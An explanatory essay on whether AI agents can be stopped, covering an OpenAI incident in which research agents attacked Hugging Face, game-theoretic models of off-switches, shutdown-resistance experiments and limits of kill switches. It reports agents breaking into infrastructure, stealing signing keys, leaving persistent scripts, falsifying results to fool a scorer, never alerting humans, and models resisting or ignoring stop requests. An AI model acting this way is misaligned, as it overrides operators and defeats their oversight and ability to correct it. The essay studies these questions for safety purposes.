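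The failure of reach was only partial, because the switch worked on the runs that responders aimed it at. Responders had difficulty listing everything that needed to stop. During the attack, agents had also put their own programs on Hugging Face's servers and on a machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented. OpenAI could not switch off those machines itself, so Hugging Face had to close its own systems and ask Modal for help. OpenAI's report describes no case of a copy of the model itself leaving the company, which would have been far harder to reverse.

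### Whether the agents resisted

OpenAI's report describes no agent that resisted being shut down, and much of what Wijk and colleagues found points to other motives. They count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed an automatic scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI wasn't running any such check.

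Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably end their runs or make them fail their task, so that the others could learn from the result. One was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". This is weak evidence that they would accept a shutdown of the group's whole project, because they gave up their runs to advance that project.

The closest thing to a mass shutdown during the attack seems to have been accidental. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed the agents, but don't know which one. The attack died down considerably afterwards. Stopping a single agent would have achieved much less, because agents passed their work on. The agent that founded the main board gave its notes to a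 newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of others.

The investigators found agents constantly planning to get past automatic checks, but only rare and weak signs of planning to avoid human attention. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents decided to wait, and one told the board that its credential no longer worked. But the investigators had agreed to study events only up to 13 July and to leave out OpenAI's response, so they did not examine how the agents behaved from 19 July onwards, when OpenAI was stopping them.

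Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and at least one refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in. No agent alerted a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some of those agents reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. A simple reporting channel might have helped the second group, though nobody has tested this on these agents. A developer can't assume that one honest agent among hundreds will speak up.

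Operators may not be able to trust the record of what agents did, either. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained actions or results that the agents had falsified, though all of these were small trials. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if the monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received. The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, which helps monitors that read it, as long as this remains true.

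### How far the evidence goes

OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the text, although the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had far more material than three people could read, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. They also admit that wanting AI companies to stay willing to invite outsiders influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting.

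Investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had put it in restricted storage. A shutdown can hinder an investigation, but it doesn't have to. Because OpenAI kept the model, it could in principle let investigators run it in isolation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to have that kind of access, as well as access to the training data.

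Journalists have mostly criticised what OpenAI left out. Forlini calls OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and notes that its report omits the instructions the agents received and is less technical than Hugging Face's account, published a month earlier. OpenAI also doesn't explain why the responders on 27 June thought the run could continue, which is a more important omission for understanding shutdown. It concedes only that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such cases. More may come out through the courts or regulators. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states have asked it to preserve documents.

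OpenAI also argues that the incident resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. In its later tests, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. That is more reassuring about customers' use of the models than about research inside the company, where every new model runs first and often without those protections.

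A single case can't show how often such failures happen. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The incident therefore wasn't isolated, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of runs that went well. The case does show that a leading developer, with monitoring in place and staff on call, saw agents breaking its rules and let them continue.

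### The new rules for stopping

In response to the failure of 27 June, OpenAI is changing what responders do when they are unsure whether an alarm is real. It is extending its chain-of-thought monitors to research runs and aims eventually to cover all work in which a model can use tools. When a monitor flags something, staff should hear of it within 30 minutes, and the most severe alarms page someone at any hour. Responders may end the experiment at once. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

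If these limits had applied on 19 July, responders would have had to pause the agents by 13:03 UTC, even if notification and the decision had each taken the full half hour. That is an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

It is less certain that the rule would have changed the outcome on 27 June. The responders that day took the alarm as real, understood the activity and judged that it didn't call for a stop. The rule works in such a case only if "false alarm" is limited to activity that didn't happen and excludes activity that happened but seemed harmless. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity. The list is to include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around barriers, so it would have covered what the responders saw in June. OpenAI also plans to spell out who has the authority to pause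 or end an activity.

Even an hour can be too long. On 11 July, the agents shared working credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first looked at Hugging Face's internal data. OpenAI is therefore building a system that automatically ends a test if the people it pages don't answer quickly, and tools that can stop every run of a given kind across the company. Axios reports that OpenAI's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

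OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. It makes that claim with hindsight, having improved its detection of exactly these behaviours while investigating them. The claim also doesn't cover false alarms. Suppose 20,000 agents run in a day and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alarm for one in a thousand of them. Responders would face 20 false alarms, which would take ten hours of work to clear at half an hour each. If they fell behind, the rule would require them to pause harmless research, and they would be under pressure to dismiss alarms as false without looking closely. An automatic shutdown would avoid the hurried judgement, but someone would still have to decide beforehand how many needless stops the company will accept.

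## Why a more capable AI may accept shutdown less readily

OpenAI's new rules specify who must stop an agent and how fast, and they assume that the agent won't resist. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gave no sign that they would. But according to an old argument, resistance becomes more likely as AI systems improve. A system will usually achieve less of its goal if somebody switches it off, so a system that can foresee this has a reason to keep running, whatever the goal is. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The argument doesn't assume that the system fears death.

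Some things, such as survival and money, are useful for achieving very different goals. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. A crude coffee-fetching robot has the same reason to avoid being switched off as a brilliant one, but it doesn't know that it has an off switch. To act on that reason, a system must predict that someone is about to stop it and find a way to prevent that, and more capable systems are better at both.

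Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent can have a use for something without pursuing it by every available means. Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they care about other things too. An AI that wants to fetch coffee and also wants to respect its owner's wishes may well stop when the owner asks. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an AI might have. The argument Thorstad objects to therefore shows that an AI has a reason to resist shutdown, but not that this reason outweighs its other reasons. Whether it does depends on what the AI has learned to value.

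Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, sought a general theorem about what an AI learns. Suppose an agent meets a situation unlike any in its training, where it can either shut down for good or move to any of nine other states that it can keep returning to. Training has fixed what the agent values in familiar situations, and the theorem assumes that every way of assigning values to the unfamiliar ones is equally likely. If the agent cares enough about the long run, it will choose shutdown only if shutdown has the highest value of the ten, which has a probability of about 10%. An agent with more alternatives would be even less likely to shut down.

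Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because language models apply what they have learned to new cases, just as someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes needs no separate lesson about albino snakes. A model that has learned to honour requests to stop may therefore honour them in situations it has not encountered before. This describes current language models better than the theorem's assumption does, but it does not establish how reliably they have learned to honour such requests.

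### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* what would give an AI a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. Their game has two players, a human and an AI that wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what that is. The AI is considering one action, whose value to the human is U. U is positive if the action would help and negative if it would do harm. The human can judge the action but can't write down a complete formula for what makes it good, so the AI has only an estimate of U.

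The AI moves first. It can act without asking, for instance by disabling the switch. It can propose the action and wait, which leaves the decision to the human, or it can switch itself off. Both players receive the same payoff:

| AI's move | If the human would allow the action | If the human would switch the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
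| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

If the human always judges correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than acting. The human allows helpful actions and stops harmful ones, so the AI gets U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative. The AI accepts the switch because the human's decision gives it information about U. It would have good reason to protect itself against a lightning strike that cut the power, because the strike would give it no such information.

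Waiting is worth less if the human makes mistakes. Take an AI that believes U follows a normal distribution with mean 1, and a human who decides wrongly 5% of the time. Compared with acting at once, waiting has one benefit and one cost. In 95% of the cases where the action would do harm, the human prevents it. In 5% of the cases where the action would help, the human blocks it by mistake. So

advantage of waiting = 0.95 × L − 0.05 × G,

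where L is the average harm the AI expects from the action, counting helpful cases as zero, and G is the average benefit, counting harmful cases as zero. With a standard deviation of 2, L is 0.396 and G is 1.396, and waiting is worth 0.306 more than acting. The table shows what happens as the AI becomes surer of its estimate, while the estimate itself stays at 1.

| Standard deviation | Expected harm L | Expected benefit G | Advantage of waiting | Highest human error rate at which waiting pays |
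|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.396 | 1.396 | 0.306 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 0.227 | 1.227 | 0.154 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 1.083 | 0.025 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 1.004 | −0.046 | 0.4% |

The advantage shrinks smoothly and reaches zero at a standard deviation of about 0.88. If the standard deviation started at 2 and fell by 10% with each new generation of the AI, the first seven successors would defer to the human and the eighth would not, even though the eighth step was the same 10% as the others. The last column shows that as the AI becomes surer, it also takes fewer human mistakes to make it stop deferring, and people are likely to make more mistakes when they judge the plans of a system that understands the problem better than they do.

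The flat error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. This changes the numbers but not the trade-off between the AI's uncertainty and the human's reliability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

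An AI can also lose its reason to defer when it sees more than the human does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI that each see only part of the situation. An AI that sees everything the human sees has no incentive to defer, because it learns nothing new from the human's decision. The paper also shows that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI less likely to defer.

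### Confidence that the AI has not earned

An AI that stops deferring isn't necessarily dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The AI in the last row of the table is in the same position if its beliefs are correct. Its action almost always helps, the human would block it by mistake more often than for good reason, and the human is on average 0.046 better off if the AI goes ahead.

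Now suppose that the AI is overconfident: it believes the standard deviation is 0.5, but the true figure is 2. It goes ahead for the same reason as before, expecting to leave the human 0.046 better off, but on average it leaves the human 0.306 worse off. This happens even though its estimate of the mean is correct and it wants to help. An operator who sees only the AI's behavior can't tell it from the one whose confidence is justified, because both act without asking.

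Overconfidence also makes the AI learn less from a human's attempt to switch it off. After such an attempt, the AI with a standard deviation of 2 should assign an 89% probability to its action being harmful. The AI with a standard deviation of 0.5 assigns only 31%, because it was so confident beforehand that a human mistake seems more likely. If an AI's model leaves out some kind of harm altogether, the AI can't learn about that harm, no matter how many times humans try to stop it because of it.

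Designers could build in extra uncertainty to be safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes the AI less useful, because it defers when it has no need to and can't choose well between its options. The more options it has, the faster its usefulness falls as uncertainty is added. Each more capable successor would therefore lose more usefulness for the same degree of deference. Designers would also have to set the uncertainty correctly again after each round of training, because deference depends on how well the new system's confidence matches its knowledge.

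In the game, the AI can learn about U only from the human's decision, a limitation that matters more as AI becomes more capable. An AI that could learn what people want in some other way might prefer to avoid shutdown, find out what they want, and then decide.

### What tests of language models have found

Nobody has built a language model to solve the Off-Switch Game, so we need experiments to learn how these models respond to shutdown. Thorstad describes the most comprehensive study he knew of, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

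Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 more clearly that the shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task left its rate at 67%. Telling it that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2%.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models had been unsure which instruction took priority. When they told three leading models to keep asking for problems even though that would trigger the shutdown, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to erase them and replace them with a more capable system, though a model that wanted to survive should have resisted more in that case. This is strong evidence against self-preservation as the general explanation,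 but confusion doesn't obviously account for Grok 4's 67%.

Thorstad adds that the study used a single task, that the models would have caused no harm by carrying on, and that most of the remaining trouble came from one model. These are good reasons not to infer that future systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The original result still raises a more modest concern for operators, because an emergency order is likely to be short and may well conflict with the agent's earlier instructions.

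Later experiments tried to remove the ambiguity. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In some tasks the shortcut meant interfering with a shutdown or a maintenance stop, and in others taking someone else's money or computing power. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. This count includes runs where the shortcut was allowed, as it was in two of the eight versions of each task.

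Two Gemini models account for about two thirds of the cases, and the other eight took the shortcut in about 2% of their runs. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the approved procedure couldn't succeed. Telling the models that the task was critical had no comparable effect. These results fit the goal of finishing the task better than the goal of survival, but a model with the goal of finishing may cause an operator just as much trouble if the shutdown comes before the task is done.

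In the largest of these experiments, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to an ordinary request to stop. The researchers inserted a request into recordings of agents at work and observed what the model did next. They used six kinds of request, ranging from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the team had cancelled the task, and inserted each kind at ten points in every recording. The recordings covered 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. With seven models, this came to 63,000 tests.

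The agents could check a digital signature to verify that a request came from their operator. With this check available, they failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results with and without the check. Its last column gives the number of times each model obeyed a false request the experimenters had hidden in a file or database result when the check was not available.

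| Model | Failed to comply, with check | Failed to comply, without check | Obeyed false requests, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Much of what looks like resistance in the third column may be caution. Agents often read text written by strangers, and an agent that obeyed every instruction to stop in such text would be easy to sabotage. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests when it couldn't check them, but it also ignored all but one of the false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the genuine requests but also most of the false ones, so a high rate of obedience without a signature check is not clearly desirable.

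The check didn't prevent every failure. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents explained that they wanted to finish or submit their work first. Others received a budget warning with an order to stop, and took the warning as a reason to work faster. These explanations may not be the true causes, but they resemble the reason in Russell's coffee example, applied to a task the user had set.

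These results don't support the claim that more capable models accept shutdown less readily. The small Qwen model complied least when it could check the request, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% of tests on each collection. But in the earlier maths experiment, the most capable models resisted most. Developers may have trained their newer models to comply, or the clearer requests may explain the difference. The two experiments used different models and methods, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

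Even a low rate of refusal matters when many agents are running, because if a developer told 20,000 agents to stop and 0.3% carried on, 60 would still be working. The developer could end those runs from outside as long as it could find them, so an agent's refusal to stop is much less serious than an attempt to block the shutdown. Biyani and colleagues tested only for refusal. They point out that an agent that persuaded its operator never to request a shutdown would score as fully compliant. Their tests also gave the agents goals in the prompt, so the results are weak evidence about goals an AI might acquire in training.

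Models may behave better when they recognise a test, and a sufficiently capable one might behave better in order to conceal its aims. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The average estimate was 95% or more for the two benchmarks and 79% for the developer sessions, which was close to the 81% for transcripts of real use. Four of the seven models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, complied in every developer session. This makes it less likely that their good results depend entirely on recognising a test, although the tested models' own estimates may differ from those of the two judges.

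### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Good behaviour in current models gives no guarantee about their successors, so some researchers want to design the incentive to resist out of the system. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved theorems about when an agent will leave its shutdown button alone. Thorstad sets out the main case. The agent can try to prevent someone from pressing the button, leave it alone, or press it itself. Suppose that the agent values continuing at 10 and shutdown at 4, and that these moves lead to a shutdown with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. Their expected values are:

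prevent: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4

leave alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

press: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

The agent prevents the shutdown. If it valued shutdown at 10 and continuing at 4, it would press the button. More generally, Thornley's theorem shows that an agent will reliably try to influence the button whenever it prefers one outcome to the other. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, that it plans ahead, and that it cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has tampered with the button.

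Thorstad replies that a request to stop can change the agent's preference. A dog would rather eat what it has found on the pavement, but it may prefer to drop the food once its owner tells it to. In the example, suppose continuing is worth −1,000 if it leads to a disaster and 10 otherwise. The agent will prefer shutdown once it thinks the chance of disaster is above about 0.6%, and an urgent request from a human could easily persuade it that the risk is that high. The agent might also dislike disobeying.

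The first part of this reply relies on the same mechanism as the Off-Switch Game, so it fails in the same way, because an agent that is sure of its own judgement will treat a request to shut down as a mistake. The second part requires that the agent has learned to care about human wishes. Thornley argues that developers will find it hard to make agents always do what people want. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of that and still stop when people warn it emphatically of a catastrophe. Neither can prove how much a future system will care about human wishes.

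Thornley's solution is to remove the agent's preference about when it shuts down. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) propose training agents to have preferences only between courses of events in which they shut down after the same amount of time. Such an agent would rather earn 20 than 5 in an hour, but it has no preference between earning 5 in one hour and 20 in two.

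Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that was indifferent between those two options would choose the first as soon as its value rose from 5 to 6, whereas an agent with no preference still wouldn't favour either. This matters because continuing and shutting down will rarely have exactly the same value. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* argues that an agent with no preference also wouldn't spend resources to resist shutdown. If it paid one coin to make a longer run more likely, it would have one coin less at every length, and would only change the odds of lengths it has no preference between.

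The researchers train this into an agent by reducing its reward when it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent learns to choose between lengths at random and to do as well as it can within whichever length it gets. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models as well as to simple agents that collect coins on a grid. The language models were then tested in a setting unlike their training, where they could pay to influence when they would shut down. All four did so 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained with a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points less often when there was little to gain from it.

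Thorstad objects that the method can make an agent much less useful. If an agent could collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one, a conventional agent would choose the long run. The new kind of agent would choose each half the time and collect 50.5 coins on average, and adding coins to the long run would widen the gap without limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, because it compares the agent only with the best possible result for a run of the same length. The loss arises only where the agent can affect how long it runs. An operator can avoid it by fixing the length, but long-running agents are valuable partly because they can decide how much time a problem needs.

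The experiments don't settle whether the property would survive repeated retraining. Developers can apply the same reward to each successor, which is an advantage over methods that depend on the AI's beliefs. But training on longer and harder tasks rewards the system for running until it finishes, which works against the lack of preference that the special reward is meant to create. The effect on language models was also only partial. Developers would have to measure it again after every round of training, in situations the training didn't cover.

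The definition also doesn't cover what an agent leaves behind. Among trajectories in which it shuts down at noon, the agent may prefer one in which a successor continues its work, and it may prefer a successor that resists shutdown. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues said that an ideal correctable AI would preserve people's ability to shut it down as the system changes. Thornley's narrower problem omits this requirement. The omission would become important if AI systems trained their own successors, because a developer would then need a separate reason to expect that the next system would also have no preference about the length of its trajectory.

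### Shutdown as the AI's own goal

A different proposal is to make the AI want to shut down, so that its competence helps the operator. In the simplest version, described in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), the agent receives a negative reward in every state except shutdown, where the reward is zero. This version is useless because the agent shuts down as soon as it can and never does any work.

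The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, and more recently Conitzer, therefore suggest giving an AI the main goal of shutting down and the second goal of helping people if it can't, then making shutdown hard to reach. Conitzer imagines two enclosures, one inside the other, with an off-switch between them. The outer one is as strong as engineers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any dangerous ability could get out, reach the switch and shut itself down. To guard against an AI that gains free access to the internet, for instance, its developer could set up a website that shuts it down when anyone visits.

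Conitzer sketches a proof that this would prevent dangerous AI, given four assumptions:

- Every dangerous combination of abilities is more than enough to escape the inner enclosure.
- Developers test a system that can escape but isn't yet dangerous before they build a dangerous one.
- That system does escape and press the switch at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

Gradual progress helps with the second assumption. Suppose, for illustration, that a single number measures capability, that escape requires 60 and that danger begins at 100. If each generation improves by less than 40, at least one must fall between 60 and 100, and its shutdown gives a warning. The other assumptions are harder to meet. The AI might delay its shutdown until it had finished other tasks, or cause damage so that people would switch it off. Developers may also fail to anticipate a dangerous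 ability and leave the AI without a way out.

The fourth assumption is the most vulnerable to repeated retraining. A developer whose new model shuts itself down has lost an expensive product and is strongly tempted to make escape a little harder. Conitzer warns that doing this without first learning why the model shut down would make the safeguard pointless. In the example, the developer might raise the requirement from 60 to 75 and then to 90, with each change allowing one more generation to work normally. But at 90, only improvements of less than 10 are sure to produce a warning, and another increase of 15 would put the requirement above the level where danger begins.

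Retraining can also remove a model's goal of shutting itself down. If a developer discards every model that shuts itself down and keeps training the rest, it will keep models that are too weak to reach the switch, but also any that have lost the goal. Both kinds would keep running, so the developer couldn't tell from this which kind it had kept.

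## How far a developer's off-switch reaches

Even an AI that never resists shutdown keeps running wherever the order to stop doesn't reach it. A model is essentially a large file of trained parameters, called weights, and several organisations may hold copies. The table lists what a developer must deal with to stop a model completely.

| What has to stop | Who can stop it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
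| Running sessions | The developer, or the customer running the agent | Moments, once someone decides |
| The service sold to customers | The developer | Hours |
| Copies at cloud companies | The cloud company | Depends on the company |
| Copies on customers' own networks | The customer | Depends on the customer |
| Research copies | The developer | Days |
| Stored weights | Whoever holds them | Days |
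| Credentials and programs that agents left elsewhere | The owner of each machine | Hours or more, once someone finds them |

### Switches the developer holds

Customers who run agents need their own off-switches, and software companies have begun to sell them. MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch can halt a company's entire account in an emergency. Axios quotes MuleSoft's claim that the order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it," but mentions no independent test. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, which found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to stop a running agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%, but it sells security products and so benefits if the problem looks large.

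Closing a whole service takes longer, but Anthropic did it in less than seven hours in June 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related restricted model. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, says Anthropic announced the same day that it had disabled both models for all customers.

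The order didn't cover Americans, but Anthropic cut them off too. McCann (2026) explains in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that the company had no reliable way to check the nationality of so many users. A developer would want to cut everyone off anyway if the danger lies in the model itself, but if it comes from a small group of users, doing so causes much more harm than a targeted cutoff because everyone else loses access too.

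Research copies of a model can take longer to stop than a public service. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and researchers may copy them, test them or build new models from them. After its alarm in July, OpenAI took ten days to find and stop the last version in the research model's family.

Even after a developer ends every session, anyone with access to the stored weights can start the model again. OpenAI reported that it had locked down the weights of the affected models by 23 July, four days after the alarm. It also removed the copies from where researchers had kept them and began changing the keys that protect the weights.

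### Switches that other organisations hold

Cloud companies also run copies of the leading models. AWS's *Data protection*, part of the manual for Amazon's model service Bedrock, explains that after a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that Amazon's staff run. There is one account per developer in each region. The developer can't enter these accounts, which helps protect customers' data but means the developer has to rely on Amazon to shut down the copies there.

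The return of Fable 5 also suggests that each cloud company has its own off-switch. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic gave a firm date, 1 July, for its own services, but for Amazon, Google and Microsoft it promised only to restore access "as quickly as possible." This is weak evidence of how fast the cloud companies could stop a model in an emergency, since they had no comparable reason to hurry when restoring one.

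Some customers run models on networks that the developer can't reach. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. When the company and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use Claude, the government argued in court that Anthropic might disrupt military operations by turning the model off.

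Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court it can neither see nor shut down its technology once the Pentagon has deployed it. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes an earlier filing, in which Anthropic's representative wrote that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and can't log in to disable a model during an operation. Anthropic had a legal interest in saying this, but one would also expect a military customer to demand such an arrangement, because an army doesn't want its supplier to be able to turn off its tools in the middle of an operation. It also doesn't want an enemy to gain that power by hacking the supplier, a risk that The Indian Express raises about kill switches in general.

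The Pentagon therefore has to stop these copies itself. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the Pentagon is removing Claude from its classified networks over six months, although replacing one model with another takes only minutes. The six months allow for an orderly replacement, and the Pentagon could presumably stop Claude much faster if it had to. But if Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in Claude, it could only warn the Pentagon and hope it acted.

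Agents can also leave behind software and credentials that keep working after their sessions end. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent installed a script on the company's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Ending that agent's session at OpenAI wouldn't have removed the script, and another agent could have sent the next command. On 9 July, agents obtained year-long access tokens for OpenAI's internal software service. Later they stole the key that service uses to sign its tokens, so they could create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them. Deleting the accounts they had already created would not have kept them out for long.

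By the time OpenAI told Hugging Face about the stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. The attack had been conspicuous enough for Hugging Face to notice. If a company had not noticed a theft, the stolen credential would have kept working until it expired or OpenAI found it.

### What gradual growth does to the switch

As AI becomes more useful, developers and customers run it in more places. Suppose that a developer has a 99% chance of finding and stopping a model in any one place, and that the places are independent of one another. The chance of stopping it everywhere is then

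0.99⁵ ≈ 95% with 5 places,

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% with 50 places, and

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7% with 500 places.

The switch works as well as before in each place, but stopping every copy goes from likely to almost impossible. In practice the failures are connected, because a complete register of copies would prevent most of them, while a gap in it could hide many copies at once. Keeping a complete register may therefore do more to preserve the ability to shut the AI down than making the switch faster.

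Agents are also getting faster, while people take as long as ever to respond to alarms. OpenAI's new rules allow up to an hour between an alarm and the decision to pause. The script on Hugging Face's servers could have fetched commands 720 times in that hour. Suppose, for illustration, that agents need four hours to do some kind of damage today and that this time halves every year. Responders who always need an hour would have three hours to spare this year, one hour next year, and none the year after.

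*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes this kind of process as a growing gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it. The paper cautions that a widening gap doesn't by itself mean control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may still have some margin. In the example, the gap widens from the start, but responders lose the ability to step in only when the margin runs out.

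Agents that run unattended for longer have more time to leave things behind, such as access tokens. If agents obtained one token a week, each valid for a year, and nobody revoked any, about 52 would be valid at any time after the first year, even if no agent ran for longer than a day. Someone would have to trace all 52 to stop the agents' work completely.

AI is also moving onto hardware that no developer supervises. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is already on phones, laptops and private networks. "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down," Wilson said. Most models small enough for a phone are much weaker than the frontier models of the same year, but they improve too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding by Epoch researchers that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of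 frontier models within a year.

### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the clearest limit on a developer's off-switch, because nobody can recall published weights. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that users can also easily get around the safeguards built into these models.

Open-weight models also limit what a developer can achieve by withdrawing a closed model, one whose weights it keeps private. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated a gap of about three months.

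If open-weight models catch up in four months, withdrawing a closed model gains little time. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so open-weight models would reach its general level around 9 October. Withdrawing it permanently on 12 June would have kept that level of capability out of open circulation for about 17 weeks. If Anthropic had discovered a danger only on 9 September, withdrawal would have gained one month. A rival's closed model might offer the same capability even sooner.

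How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the measure. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different combined score and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on hacking. On short tasks it did about as well as a closed model from February 2026, but on longer attacks against simulated networks it did only as well as one from November 2025. The lag on hacking was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models.

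In October Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model, the newer GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months in hacking. It also found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. By the hacking estimate, a developer that withdrew a model after three months because of its hacking ability might gain three or four months, rather than the one month that the general average implies.

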